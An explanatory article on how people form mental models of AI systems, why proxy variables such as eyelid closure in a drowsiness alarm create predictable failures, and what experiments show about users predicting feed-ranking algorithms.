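# How users learn what an AI system measures and where it fails: mental models and proxy variables

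## What a mental model and a proxy variable are

A mental model is the internal picture a person uses to predict and explain what a system does. Anyone who works with an artificial intelligence (AI) system has one, with or without training, and uses it to decide when to rely on the system. Mental models often go wrong because the system measures a proxy variable, which usually goes along with what the user cares about but is not the same thing. For example, a camera in a car cannot record a driver's attention, so the software uses the direction of the driver's gaze.

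Users who don't know that an AI system measures a stand-in for the real quantity will be surprised when the two differ. Telling them about the stand-in might fix this, but whether it does is an empirical question, and stating that question precisely requires defining a few terms.

### Mental models

The usual definitions come from two 1983 publications. One of them, Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models*, applied the term "mental model" to how people use devices. People form models of the things they use so that they can "run" them, for example by imagining pressing a button and working out what would happen. Norman found that these models are usually inaccurate, but they only need to be good enough for the person to use the device.

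Norman watched reasonably experienced users solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem on every type of calculator, although only the simplest type needed clearing. One woman wrote down partial results because she was afraid of wiping the calculator's memory by mistake. These habits took little effort and saved the users from having to remember each machine's rules, so they had no pressing reason to find out how the buttons worked. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report from the US National Academies, describes a similar result from Mayer and Bayman, who asked students to predict what a calculator would do after a series of key presses. The students all had experience with calculators but disagreed about whether the machine computes after a number key, after an operation key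 such as plus, or only after the equals key. People can apparently use a device for a long time without correcting a wrong model of how it works.

The other publication is the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models*, which is about thinking in general. It describes a mental model as having parts that match the parts of the situation it represents. Green, in *Models Arguments Decisions*, describes these parts as mental tokens that correspond to actual entities, with properties and relations that correspond too. A stick figure is a fair comparison, since it keeps the arrangement of a body but leaves out details such as fingers.

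Johnson-Laird's theory also predicts that people will typically make the mistake of considering a single possibility and overlooking others that fit the facts equally well. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives this puzzle: Al is a blood relative of Ben, and Ben is a blood relative of Cath, so is Al a blood relative of Cath? Many people answer yes because they picture one line of descent and don't consider that Al and Cath could be Ben's parents. If the same habit carries over to devices, a user who pictures an alarm going off because of danger will not readily think of other causes.

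*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI, counts knowledge of the system's "limits and boundary conditions" as part of a good mental model of an AI system, along with the ability to predict and simulate its operation.

### Functional and structural models

A person with a functional model of a system knows which inputs lead to which outputs but nothing about what happens in between, while a person with a structural model knows how the system works inside.

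*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) applied the distinction in two tutorials for a music recommender. Every participant learned that the program would try to play music by artists similar to the one they had named. Half of them also learned that the program judged similarity by a standard measure of how important particular words are in descriptions of each artist, and that those descriptions came from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages. This extra instruction took fifteen minutes and was meant to give them a structural model.

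Researchers define functional and structural models differently. For Kulesza and colleagues, a functional model is knowing how to use a thing. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, 2026), a review of 88 studies, describes it as knowing how the system behaves. A person may know what every button is for and still have no idea what the system will output on the next case, so the second definition is more useful for questions about reliance. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) treats a structural model as a functional model plus knowledge of the system's workings. That definition is convenient for an experiment, but someone can know that a program is a neural network of a certain design and still be unable to say what it will answer.

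A functional model can be very simple and still predict well. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) describe a novice who thinks that a computer remembers what they typed once they press "save". The novice knows nothing about disks or memory but correctly predicts that switching off without saving will lose the work, yet is stuck when the computer fails to start. According to *Mental models*, course notes from UC Irvine, functional models suit everyday use and structural ones suit breakdowns, but people have trouble acquiring a structural model from use alone.

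At the extreme, a functional model would reproduce a system's behaviour perfectly. The National Academies report calls this a "surrogate", which always gives the right answer but doesn't explain it. The report also says that an adequate surrogate is hard to construct even for a pocket calculator, and that it is doubtful that people ever carry one in their heads. Real functional models are therefore partial, and it matters a lot which part is missing.

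People often make sense of a new system by comparing it to something they know. New users of word processors used to think of them as typewriters, which helped them with the letter keys but caused trouble with the return key. People frequently compare AI to a human being. Google PAIR's design guidebook describes a program that labels email. Someone who has always labelled messages by hand will assume that the program also reads each message and considers what it means. It may instead use the time of day the message was sent, or its length.

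### Targets, proxies and missing information

The email user wants the labels to sort messages by meaning and importance. Meaning and importance are the target, which is what the system is meant to track. (Norman's phrase "target system" refers instead to the device itself.) The time of day and the length of the message are inputs, pieces of information that the system receives. They are also proxy variables, because the system uses these measurable quantities in place of the target. Not every input is a proxy. For example, a kitchen scale measures weight, which is what the cook wants to know.

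A proxy can be an input to a system, as in the email case or when an alarm uses eyelid closure to detect drowsiness. It can also be the outcome that developers train a system to predict. Training means adjusting a system until its outputs match the recorded outcomes of past cases. Sometimes the records don't contain the target, so developers use a recorded substitute, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need.

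Suppose the makers of a drowsiness alarm had thousands of hours of driving data but no record of which drivers were drowsy. They might train the software to predict when the car would drift out of its lane. If the software made that prediction from measurements of the driver's eyelids, both its input and its output would be proxies for drowsiness.

Input proxies are easier to discover than outcome proxies. A driver can find an input proxy by experiment, at least in a parked car with the system running, by closing their eyes and hearing the alarm sound. This kind of experiment doesn't reveal an outcome proxy. Every input may look sensible, and the system may do very well on its developers' tests, because those tests compare its output with the same proxy. If lane drift is the proxy for drowsiness, more data or a better algorithm would bring the output closer to lane drift, but closer to drowsiness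 only to the extent that the two agree.

An unobservable is information relevant to the outcome that the system does not receive, such as how long the driver slept last night. The user may still know it, which is one reason to keep a person involved.

Proxies and unobservables both help determine where a system fails. A system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Google PAIR's guidebook gives the example of a photo app that tags pictures of a particular friend but misses some that show her from behind. Most people recognise their friends from behind, so a user who assumes that the app recognises people as humans do will misjudge its error boundary.

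### A drowsiness alarm

Suppose a car has a drowsiness alarm that measures how far and how long the driver's eyelids close. Over 1,000 one-minute intervals of driving, the driver is drowsy in 100 and alert in 900. The alarm sounds in 80 of the drowsy intervals and 45 of the alert ones, so 80 of its 125 alarms, or 64%, are correct.

Now separate the intervals with low sun, when drivers squint, from the rest.

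| | Drowsy intervals | Alarms while drowsy | Alert intervals | Alarms while alert | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10 | 8 | 100 | 40 | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Elsewhere | 90 | 72 | 800 | 5 | 72 of 77 (94%) |
| All driving | 100 | 80 | 900 | 45 | 80 of 125 (64%) |

The overall figure of 64% doesn't hold in either ordinary light or low sun. The alarm catches 80% of drowsy intervals in both, and drowsiness is about as common in low sun (9% of intervals) as in ordinary light (10%). But the rate of false alarms rises from 5 in 800 alert intervals in ordinary light to 40 in 100 in low sun. An alarm therefore raises the chance that the driver is drowsy from 10% to 94% in ordinary light, but only from 9% to 17% in low sun.

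One driver of this car might believe that it detects drowsiness, while another knows that it detects closed eyelids. Both have functional models, and neither knows anything about the camera or the software. The drivers disagree only about what the input is.

| Situation | Prediction from "it detects drowsiness" | Prediction from "it detects closed eyelids" |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, eyes open | Silence | Silence |
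| Drowsy, eyes closing | Alarm | Alarm |
| Alert, squinting into low sun | Silence | Possible false alarm |
| Drowsy, eyes open | Alarm | Silence |

The first driver turns into the evening sun wide awake and doesn't expect the alarm to sound. When it does, this driver has no reason to trust it less than usual and may pull over unnecessarily, or may decide after a few such evenings that the alarm is broken and switch it off. The second driver expects false alarms on that stretch of road and expects them to stop once the sun is out of the way.

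The last row shows the dangerous case. A drowsy driver can stare ahead with open eyes. Suppose this is why no alarm sounded in 20 of the drowsy intervals. The first driver takes the silence to mean that they are fit to drive. This is overreliance, which means acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to the system, when the output is wrong or the system is unfit for the task. The second driver has reason to discount the silence, but only if they think of it, and drowsiness makes it harder to look for counterexamples.

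Predictability is how often a person correctly predicts a system's output on a new case. The first driver, who expects an alarm in every drowsy interval and in no other, is right in 935 of the 1,000 intervals. This high score helps explain how a false belief could survive months of use. In low sun, the same driver is right in only 68 of 110 intervals. A test of people's mental models that used a random sample of driving would hardly distinguish the two drivers, so the test has to include cases where the proxy and the target disagree.

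The second driver's model is limited too. It doesn't include how hard a squint sets off the alarm, and 60 of the 100 low-sun intervals when the driver is alert pass without an alarm, so this driver can expect more false alarms but can't predict in which minutes they will come. Knowing the proxy is also not enough to decide how to respond, because a driver who ignores every alarm in low sun will ignore 8 real ones. It is sensible to rely instead on information the alarm doesn't receive, such as how little the driver slept the night before.

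### How researchers study these questions

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they reconstruct it from what people say and do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, list interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests and drawings as methods, and warn that each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. They also criticize researchers for using "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory", an informal and often partial belief that people form, without instruction, about how a system works. An interview may bring out a folk theory that the person never acts on, and a prediction test can miss the reasons behind a correct guess.

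Theoretical arguments can establish whether a complex system must be hard to explain or only tends to be, but not how users will interpret the explanation. Researchers study this in laboratory experiments where people predict a system's output on new cases. The experimenter knows the right answers and can change one thing at a time to identify causes, but the tasks are usually short and mistakes have little consequence for participants. Some experiments run over many rounds with feedback, which can show whether people find an error boundary through experience.

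Other experiments vary the explanation that people receive. In the 2013 paper, Kulesza and colleagues distinguish an explanation's soundness, or how truthful it is to the system, from its completeness, or how much of the system it covers. An explanation of the alarm that mentions eyelids but leaves out the threshold is sound but incomplete. In their earlier music study, they scored understanding with six multiple-choice questions, weighted by confidence, and described the score as a "reasonable proxy" for understanding of the whole system. Scores in experiments of this kind are themselves proxy variables, so a participant can do well on the questions and badly with the system.

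Field studies observe people using a system in their jobs, where the consequences are real and people often have information that the system lacks. These studies can seldom separate the effect of the mental model from that of workload or management. Crash investigations reconstruct single events in great detail and can establish that a system measured the wrong thing at a critical moment. Because they examine only failures, they can't provide a failure rate, and investigators often have to infer what the driver believed.

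Language models are a harder case for studies of users because they accept almost any request, and even their makers find it difficult to say which requests they will get wrong. The most direct evidence on proxy variables would come from trials in which the interface shows only some users what the system measures, and researchers compare how well each group predicts its mistakes.

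## Theoretical arguments about complexity and explanation

Many people think that modern AI systems are too complex to explain to the people who use them. If they are right, telling users about proxy variables can only help so much, because whatever a user learns will be a small part of what the system does. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. An explanation that a person can hold in mind is much shorter than a full description of a complex system.
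2. A shorter description leaves out some of the cases that the system handles.
3. The cases it leaves out tend to be rare.
4. The failures that matter most are often rare too.

An explanation short enough to use will tend to omit the failures that matter most. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explanations lose more detail as systems grow, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that the lost detail can include rare cases.

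The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. Suppose an explanation leaves out 2% of cases and the system fails badly in 1%. Both groups are rare, but they might not overlap, so the argument also needs a reason to think they do.

### How much a person can take in

Too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can usefully contain. Sarkar infers that explaining a larger model requires more compression. Pictures can carry more than text, but for any given form of explanation, the compression needed still grows with the model. According to AI Frontiers, the weights of an advanced model (the numbers that training adjusts) fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a ratio of roughly a billion to one.

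People can also struggle to understand much smaller systems. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes an early credit-scoring system that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months. The score fell to 30 after six months and to 27 after a year and a half, and it didn't return to 39 until seven and a half years. A rejected applicant who is told only that "length of residence" counted against them will probably assume that staying longer helps, but for some years it may not. A full account of every such rule would be accurate, but few applicants would finish reading it. The US Federal Reserve Board has said that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

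Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by keeping the system simple. Selbst and Barocas think modern credit scores avoid such convoluted rules, probably because lenders must by law give reasons for a refusal. A simple model may be about as accurate as a complex one when it uses a moderate number of meaningful measurements, but it usually does much worse with images, sound or text.

Another way around the limit is to explain one output at a time. LIME, a widely used program, makes many small changes to an input, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple rule to the results. The user doesn't have to understand the whole system at once and can ask about another case later. But the rule is meant to be accurate only for inputs similar to the one it explains. That is fine for a doctor reviewing a diagnosis the system has already made, but less useful to a driver who wants to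 know what an alarm will do around the next bend.

### Losing detail and losing cases

Sarkar calls explanation a lossy compression, since only a complete listing of a network's weights and internal activity would capture everything behind a prediction. That seems right, but the lost detail is structural, and a person can do without much of it and still predict every case correctly. Someone who knows only that a calculator adds two numbers can predict every sum that fits on the display without knowing anything about its circuits. Sarkar makes a similar point about physics, where equations for the flow of a fluid work well although they ignore its particles. He also mentions the "lottery ticket hypothesis", which holds that a large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If so, the large network's behaviour is less complicated than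 its number of weights suggests.

An essay in AI Frontiers has a better argument that a short explanation of a model leaves out cases. If a paragraph could capture what a huge model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. The essay quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

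The essay mainly criticises mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. One of its examples is a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out a specific task, but the group did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This short description of the model's inner workings did leave out cases, but AI Frontiers accepts that a higher-level analysis is often enough to predict what a complex system will do. The evidence therefore counts against short structural models much more than against short functional ones.

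### Which cases get left out

If a summary is written to fit as many cases as possible, the exceptions will be rare. AI Frontiers argues that much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those situations. It also cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

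But a summary can describe the failures instead of the common cases. "It gives false alarms in low sun" is a very short description of the drowsiness alarm, and it covers most of the false alarms. Sarkar describes someone who writes a program to fix spelling errors in a document. The program can't handle specialist jargon, so she checks those words by hand. Sarkar uses this example to show that an incorrect program can be useful. This one is useful partly because its user can say in a few words where it goes wrong. A short description of failures is only possible if they have something in common that a person can name.

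How rare a condition is also depends on the user. Low sun made up 11% of the driving in the example, but someone who drives west every evening may face it on most working days.

Developers tend to notice and fix common serious failures, so those that remain may be rare, except where the tests contain the same flaw as the system. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others. This was probably because hospitals treated these patients quickly and aggressively. The model had no data on that treatment, so it linked the good outcomes to asthma. It was very accurate on the test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that care. The flaw involved a common condition and can be described in one sentence. The researchers found it because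 the model's predictions were sums of separate effects, which they could plot and read one by one.

The argument from complexity is therefore strongest for irregular failures. Failures caused by a proxy or missing information often follow a pattern that a short explanation can describe.

### Moray's theory of reduced models

Users also simplify systems for themselves. The psychologist Neville Moray studied people who supervise automated plants, such as nuclear power stations, which have too many instruments for anyone to track. *Mental Workload, Mental Models, and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 2001) describes how an experienced operator merges many variables into a few concepts. A set of flows and pressures becomes "a pump", and several pumps become "the cooling system". Because the variables in a working plant are strongly correlated, the operator can check a few and estimate the rest, which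 is why experts can run a plant with less effort than beginners.

Moray calls such a mental model a homomorphism, which is a mapping that merges elements but keeps the relations between them. Let *s* be the state of the plant and *T(s)* the state that follows it. Let *h(s)* be the operator's simplified version of a state, and let *M* be the operator's rule for what happens next. The model works if

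*h(T(s)) = M(h(s))*

The condition means that simplifying the present state and then predicting gives the same answer as waiting and then simplifying what happened. It fails when two states look the same to the operator but lead to results that look different, because no rule *M* can then predict both results correctly.

A driver who thinks that the alarm detects drowsiness does not distinguish between being alert with open eyes and being alert with a squint, and so cannot predict the false alarms that squinting causes. Treating a proxy as its target does no harm until something makes the two differ, as low sun does when it makes an alert driver squint.

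*A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* (Moray, 1990) lists several sources of error. The operator may connect causes in a way that doesn't match the plant, or the plant may change so that an old model no longer fits. Errors also arise when the operator has to work back from a failure to its cause, because many different faults can make "the cooling system" fail and the simplified model doesn't show which one to look for.

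Teaching people more theory may not solve this. One operator might say the steam temperature rose because somebody turned a control clockwise, while another might say it rose because somebody increased the flow of neutrons. Moray suggests that people store these two kinds of knowledge in separate mental models, built from different variables and with no links between them. That could be why lessons in theory often fail to make experienced operators better at finding faults. If Moray is right, a user could also learn a correct structural explanation of an AI system and still predict its behaviour from an older, wrong functional model.

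An established mental model is also hard to dislodge. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) summarises Moray's theory of "cognitive lockup", in which a user may fit surprising behaviour into their existing model, especially after long experience has made them confident. In the paper's study, office workers used a display that estimated whether their manager was free to talk. One worker believed that the manager set the display by hand and, when it showed "busy" while the manager was free, supposed that the manager hadn't yet pressed the key. Tullio and colleagues doubt that lockup is the right explanation, because Moray's theory is about experts and several participants had little confidence in their own models. They suggest that the display may instead have given people too little information about how the system combined its inputs.

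If Moray is right, the argument from complexity still applies to a longer explanation, because the user will shorten it. What the user keeps will depend largely on what they have seen so far, so they are most likely to leave out rare cases.

### Inscrutable and nonintuitive systems

A system can also be hard to understand without being complex. Selbst and Barocas distinguish several problems that people often conflate. A system is secret if its owner doesn't disclose the rules. It is inscrutable if the rules are available but so numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but can't see why they would hold.

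They treat inscrutability as a failure of simulation, meaning that a person can't work through the rules in their head to get from an input to the output. Four mathematical properties affect how hard this is:

- **Linearity.** In a linear model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes, so people can extrapolate.
- **Monotonicity.** In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. The credit score for length of residence broke this rule.
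- **Continuity.** In a continuous model, the output never jumps suddenly after a tiny change in an input.
- **Dimensionality.** This is the number of variables. People can picture two or three on a graph, but not twenty.

A nonintuitive system can be easy on all four counts. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people from the fruit they eat for breakfast. Such a rule is easy to apply, but nobody could say why it works. Selbst and Barocas call a relation "nonintuitive" when people can't use intuition to make sense of it, even after the rule has been disclosed. They distinguish this from an "unintuitive" result, which is surprising but makes sense once someone explains it, and a "counterintuitive" one, which is the opposite of what people expect. The asthma result was both unintuitive and counterintuitive. Insisting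 on causal relations wouldn't necessarily help, since real causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

Telling people what a system measures should help them predict its errors most when they already know what else affects that measurement. Suppose a drowsiness alarm measured how often the driver changes the radio station, and this worked as well as measuring eyelids. Drivers who knew the rule could predict when the alarm would sound, but they would have much more trouble predicting when it would be wrong. People know that sunlight makes them squint, so they can work out when their eyelids would narrow even though they were alert. They have no similar knowledge about changing radio stations. The explanation of the radio alarm is short and leaves out no cases, so the argument from complexity doesn't apply, yet the user still can't find the error boundary.

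### Random output

Norman wanted designers to work from an accurate, consistent and complete conceptual model of the system and convey it to users. Language models can give different answers to the same request, and Hoefer (2025) argues in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* that this randomness makes a complete conceptual model "much more difficult or even impossible".

Randomness alone does not make a complete model of a system impossible. A complete model of a fair die gives each face a probability of one in six. Randomness does limit how well anyone can predict a single result. If a language model answers a certain question with "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in the rest, a person who knew everything about it would predict "yes" and be right 70% of the time. Randomness is also not an essential part of a language model. The model computes a probability for each possible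 next piece of text, and the software around it draws one at random. Developers can set the software to take the most probable piece every time, which removes most of the variation, but users would still find it hard to say which questions the model will get wrong.

Hoefer names two other obstacles that are probably more serious. People who talk to a system in ordinary language tend to credit it with human qualities it lacks. Companies also replace the underlying model without changing the interface, so a user's mental model can go out of date with no visible sign, one of the errors Moray described.

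### Computational and cognitive complexity

The main reply to this argument is that it confuses two kinds of complexity. A system is computationally complex if it takes a lot of calculation to run, and cognitively complex if people find it hard to understand. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact*, give the example of a deep neural network that labels pictures as cats or dogs. Almost anyone can predict its answers by looking at the pictures, even though nobody can follow its calculations.

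On this reply, a shorter description doesn't have to leave out cases. "It says which animal is in the picture" can be short because the listener already knows how to recognise cats and dogs. This also answers the point about building a smaller model. Engineers can't turn that sentence into a tiny program, because it only works for somebody who has already learned the difference. Hinton was right that there are no simple rules for spotting a pedestrian, but people don't need such rules to predict what a good pedestrian detector will do.

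Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- **Available.** The concept behind it comes readily to mind. An algorithm that separates crows from ravens fails this for most people.
- **Compact.** Its behaviour forms a single idea. An algorithm that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common does not.
- **Aligned.** The person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. An inaccurate cat detector fails here, as does a random number generator.

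None of these conditions depends on how much calculation the algorithm does. A program that ranks texts by counting words such as "I" and "my" is very simple to run, but people who see only the rankings may never think of pronouns. When the researchers tested the theory on rankings of social media posts, people were 85% accurate at predicting algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% accurate for the others. Part of the theory is close to true by definition, since a person who has the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does can hardly fail to predict the algorithm's output. The more informative claim is that some very complex algorithms meet the conditions and some very simple ones don't.

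The reply does not show that people can predict a system's errors. Suppose the network is right about 9,900 pictures out of 10,000. A person who always predicts the animal that is really there will foresee those 9,900 answers and miss all 100 mistakes. Likewise, the driver who believed that the alarm detects drowsiness made 65 wrong predictions, which were exactly the alarm's 20 misses and 45 false alarms. Anyone who assumes that a system always measures its target correctly will predict its output as often as it is accurate, and will be wrong exactly when it errs. The argument from complexity was missing this overlap between wrong predictions and system errors. Popowski and colleagues note that predicting what an AI will do is a different task from detecting its mistakes.

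Greater accuracy makes such a person better at predicting the system overall, but it also gives them fewer mistakes to learn from. To foresee the remaining mistakes, they need a concept that matches what the system responds to. For a drowsiness alarm, "closed eyelids" is a simple concept that people already have, and it predicts the alarm better than drowsiness does. For some errors, there may be no such concept. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, but an image recogniser labelled the original a panda and the altered copy a gibbon.

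## Experiments in which people predict an algorithm

One large experiment is the main evidence for the theory that people can predict a complex algorithm when it follows an idea they already have. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict how the same algorithm would rank other posts. Some algorithms ranked posts by a simple count, while others used large language models, so the experiment directly tests whether complexity makes an algorithm harder to predict.

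### How the criteria fit together

The theory's three criteria are that an algorithm be available, compact and aligned. They come from an account of how people form mental models, which Popowski and colleagues trace to Johnson-Laird and Norman. To predict an algorithm's output, a person has to recognise what the system responds to, represent it as a single working picture, and apply that picture to a new case. Each criterion describes what the algorithm needs for one of these steps to succeed.

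Recognition depends on availability, or how easily the concept comes to mind. For example, users are unlikely to guess that a feed favours posts by people who would otherwise get no replies, although real platforms have used this objective. Availability depends on what the interface displays. People readily think of likes because every post shows a like count, and would think of them less if the platform hid it.

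How well people can represent a quantity depends on how compact it is. Psychologists have found that people remember and reason with "chunks", familiar groupings that they treat as one thing. Chess experts can reconstruct a board after a brief look because they see groups of pieces where a novice sees individual ones. In the same way, a social media user may merge likes, replies and retweets into "engagement", but can't merge "engagement minus toxicity plus recency" into a single concept. Similarly, according to *Constructing concepts without feedback*, people who sort objects without correction nearly always settle on a rule about one feature, and there is only weak evidence that they can learn rules involving two or more.

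Application depends on alignment, which here means that a person and an algorithm apply a concept in the same way. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether a system has human values. A person and an algorithm can apply the same concept differently because the algorithm makes mistakes or because the person has a different idea of what counts as toxic or funny, so the same algorithm can be aligned for one user and not for another.

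According to the theory, an algorithm that meets two of the criteria will be about as hard to predict as one that meets none. This is a bold prediction, because a familiar concept might be expected to help people at least a little even when the algorithm applies it imperfectly.

### What participants did

The posts came from the home feeds of many Twitter/X users, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o picked out the political ones. Each post showed its text, date and number of likes, views, replies and retweets. Each participant saw the output of only one algorithm, and about 50 people saw each algorithm's output.

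Participants first studied a feed for at least a minute. It contained six posts that the algorithm ranked very high and six that it ranked very low, and they could add more. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then answered ten practice questions, each asking which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each one whether they were right. Next came a test of 30 more questions without feedback. Participants earned ten cents for every correct answer above 15, the score expected from random guessing. At the end, they described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did.

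Every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. This made the task easier than predicting the order of a real feed, where a user would often have to compare posts that the algorithm ranks close together.

The researchers included at least two algorithms for every combination of the criteria. The five algorithms that met all three ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, factual presentation or writing quality. The other 20 failed at least one criterion, and some were deliberately contrived.

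| Algorithm | How it ranked posts | Criteria it failed | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Most likes first | None | Highest of all |
| Factual | GPT-4o's rating of how factual the post's presentation was | None | About 80% or more |
| Commas | Commas as a share of all punctuation | Available | About 60% or less |
| Time-related | GPT-4o's rating of how much the text mentioned time | Available | Slightly above 60% |
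| Split quality | By writing quality or its reverse, depending on whether the post had more likes than the median | Compact | About 60% or less |
| Noisy likes | Most likes first, with some posts swapped at random | Aligned | Slightly above 60% |
| Noisy grammatical features | A formula combining pronouns, word length and punctuation, with random swaps | All three | About 60% or less |

Popowski and colleagues sorted the algorithms into these categories themselves, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classed "achievement" as available because people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing their successes. If participants had predicted an algorithm unexpectedly well, the researchers could easily have found a reason why it met the criteria after all. They registered the study in advance, which reduces this risk, but they didn't measure the criteria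 independently. To measure availability, they suggest showing people a feed, asking them to list plausible algorithms, and counting how often they name the real one.

### The results

Accuracy averaged 85% for the five qualifying algorithms and 54% for the other 20. The two groups did not overlap, since accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable qualifying algorithm and 61.6% for the most predictable of the others.

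The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how each criterion, and each combination of criteria, changed the odds of a correct answer. Only the combination of all three had a statistically significant effect. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant had about a 48% chance of answering correctly when the algorithm met none of the criteria, between 49% and 58% when it met one or two, and 89% when it met all three. (The 89% is higher than the 85% average because people who did very badly pull the average down.) Meeting only one or two criteria therefore helped very little, as the theory predicts.

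This is less surprising for the noisy algorithms than for the others. Nobody can foresee a random swap, so even someone who knew the algorithm ranked by likes would have got some answers wrong. Algorithms such as the comma ranking provide stronger evidence, because someone who knew the rule could have predicted their results almost perfectly.

The criteria can also be met to different degrees, although the analysis treated each one as either met or not. People predicted the likes algorithm significantly better than the other four that qualified. Popowski and colleagues suggest that likes are especially available because people already expect feeds to use them.

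### A familiar idea matters more than a simple calculation

Participants found one ranking algorithm much easier to predict than another, even though it was far harder to compute. It ranked posts by factual presentation, which required a large language model to read each post and rate it from 0 to 1, and people predicted its ranking about 80% of the time or better. Few could predict the other algorithm, which ranked posts by their share of commas, a measure that takes a line or two of code to compute.

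The time-related algorithm is a closer comparison to the factual ranking. Both used GPT-4o to rate each post from 0 to 1, so they needed about the same amount of computation, but participants were right about the time-related algorithm only slightly more than 60% of the time. The reason seems to be that people expect a political feed to distinguish news from opinion but don't expect it to rank posts by how much they mention time. This is only one pair of algorithms, but the amount of computation seems unlikely to explain the result.

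Finding the right concept was much harder than using it. The researchers rated how well each participant's description matched the real algorithm, from 0 to 3. Participants with a complete match were right 97.5% of the time, and those with a strong but incomplete match were right 90% of the time. A few people did guess the comma rule, so it was possible to discover.

Most of the problems caused by poor alignment also arose before the test began. Participants often tried an idea during the practice questions and abandoned it when it failed, whereas the theory predicts that people will make mistakes when they apply a concept to a new case. One person given the noisy version of the factual ranking correctly thought at first that it separated news from opinion, but gave up on the idea and ended with no explanation of the ranking.

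### What people believed

Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described a model that closely matched their algorithm. Of those, 125 were in the five qualifying conditions and eight were in the other 20.

Most of the rest relied on what they already associated with social media or politics. When the algorithm ignored engagement, 44% of participants still believed that engagement mattered. The corresponding figures for other features were 19% for posting time, 17% for partisan leaning and 6% for controversy. The design probably encouraged some of these beliefs, since every post displayed its engagement figures and the instructions mentioned engagement and posting time as possible factors. But many participants kept these beliefs even after ten practice questions in which they could have learned that the features didn't matter.

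About half of the participants (652) described a model with a single feature. Others started with one feature and added more when a practice question contradicted their model. One person first thought that the feed put new posts on top, then decided after several wrong answers that engagement also counted and that political content might too. More than 50 participants described adding features like this. They hardly ever said how the features combined, so almost any ranking would have been consistent with what they believed. For example, believing that the feed has "something to do with" views, dates and Donald Trump isn't enough to predict which of two posts will come first.

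These folk theories were mostly of little help in predicting the algorithm. People whose mental model was completely wrong predicted correctly 55% of the time on average, little better than guessing. Popowski and colleagues think such loose collections of features can also make people overconfident, because users never combine the features and test the result.

### Predicting well for the wrong reason

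About 8% of participants scored 80% or more even though their model matched the real algorithm weakly or not at all. One woman put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm she was predicting used a formula involving likes, retweets and views. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns made almost perfect predictions by ranking posts lower if they were 15, 16 or 17 days old.

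These participants had found their own proxies. A user may predict the system's output from word count because, in the cases they have seen, word count correlates with whatever the system uses. The user normally doesn't know that word count is a substitute.

To see how well such substitutes could work, Popowski and colleagues measured how often the two algorithms in each pair would put the same post first.

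| Real algorithm | What a person might use in its place | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Views, replies or retweets | 100% |
| Writing quality | Lack of toxicity | 85% |
| Ratio of likes, retweets and views | Retweets | 82% |
| Ratio of likes, retweets and views | Right-wing content | 79% |
| Factual | Lack of toxicity | 77% |

If a person consistently applies a substitute, their accuracy equals the share of pairs on which the substitute agrees with the real algorithm. Someone who ranked posts by politeness when the algorithm ranked them by writing quality would therefore be right about 85% of the time. If the practice questions were typical, this person would have about a one-in-five chance of getting all ten right and seeing no evidence against their belief. Even people who saw such evidence might not have changed their minds, since participants regularly kept incorrect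 models that were right about 70% of the time.

This probably also raised accuracy for the qualifying algorithms. Participants predicted the writing-quality algorithm nearly 80% of the time or better, even though unusually few gave a completely matching description of it, compared with the other four qualifying algorithms. Some of them may have been responding to politeness. High accuracy shows that people could predict the ranking on these posts, but not that they understood what determined it.

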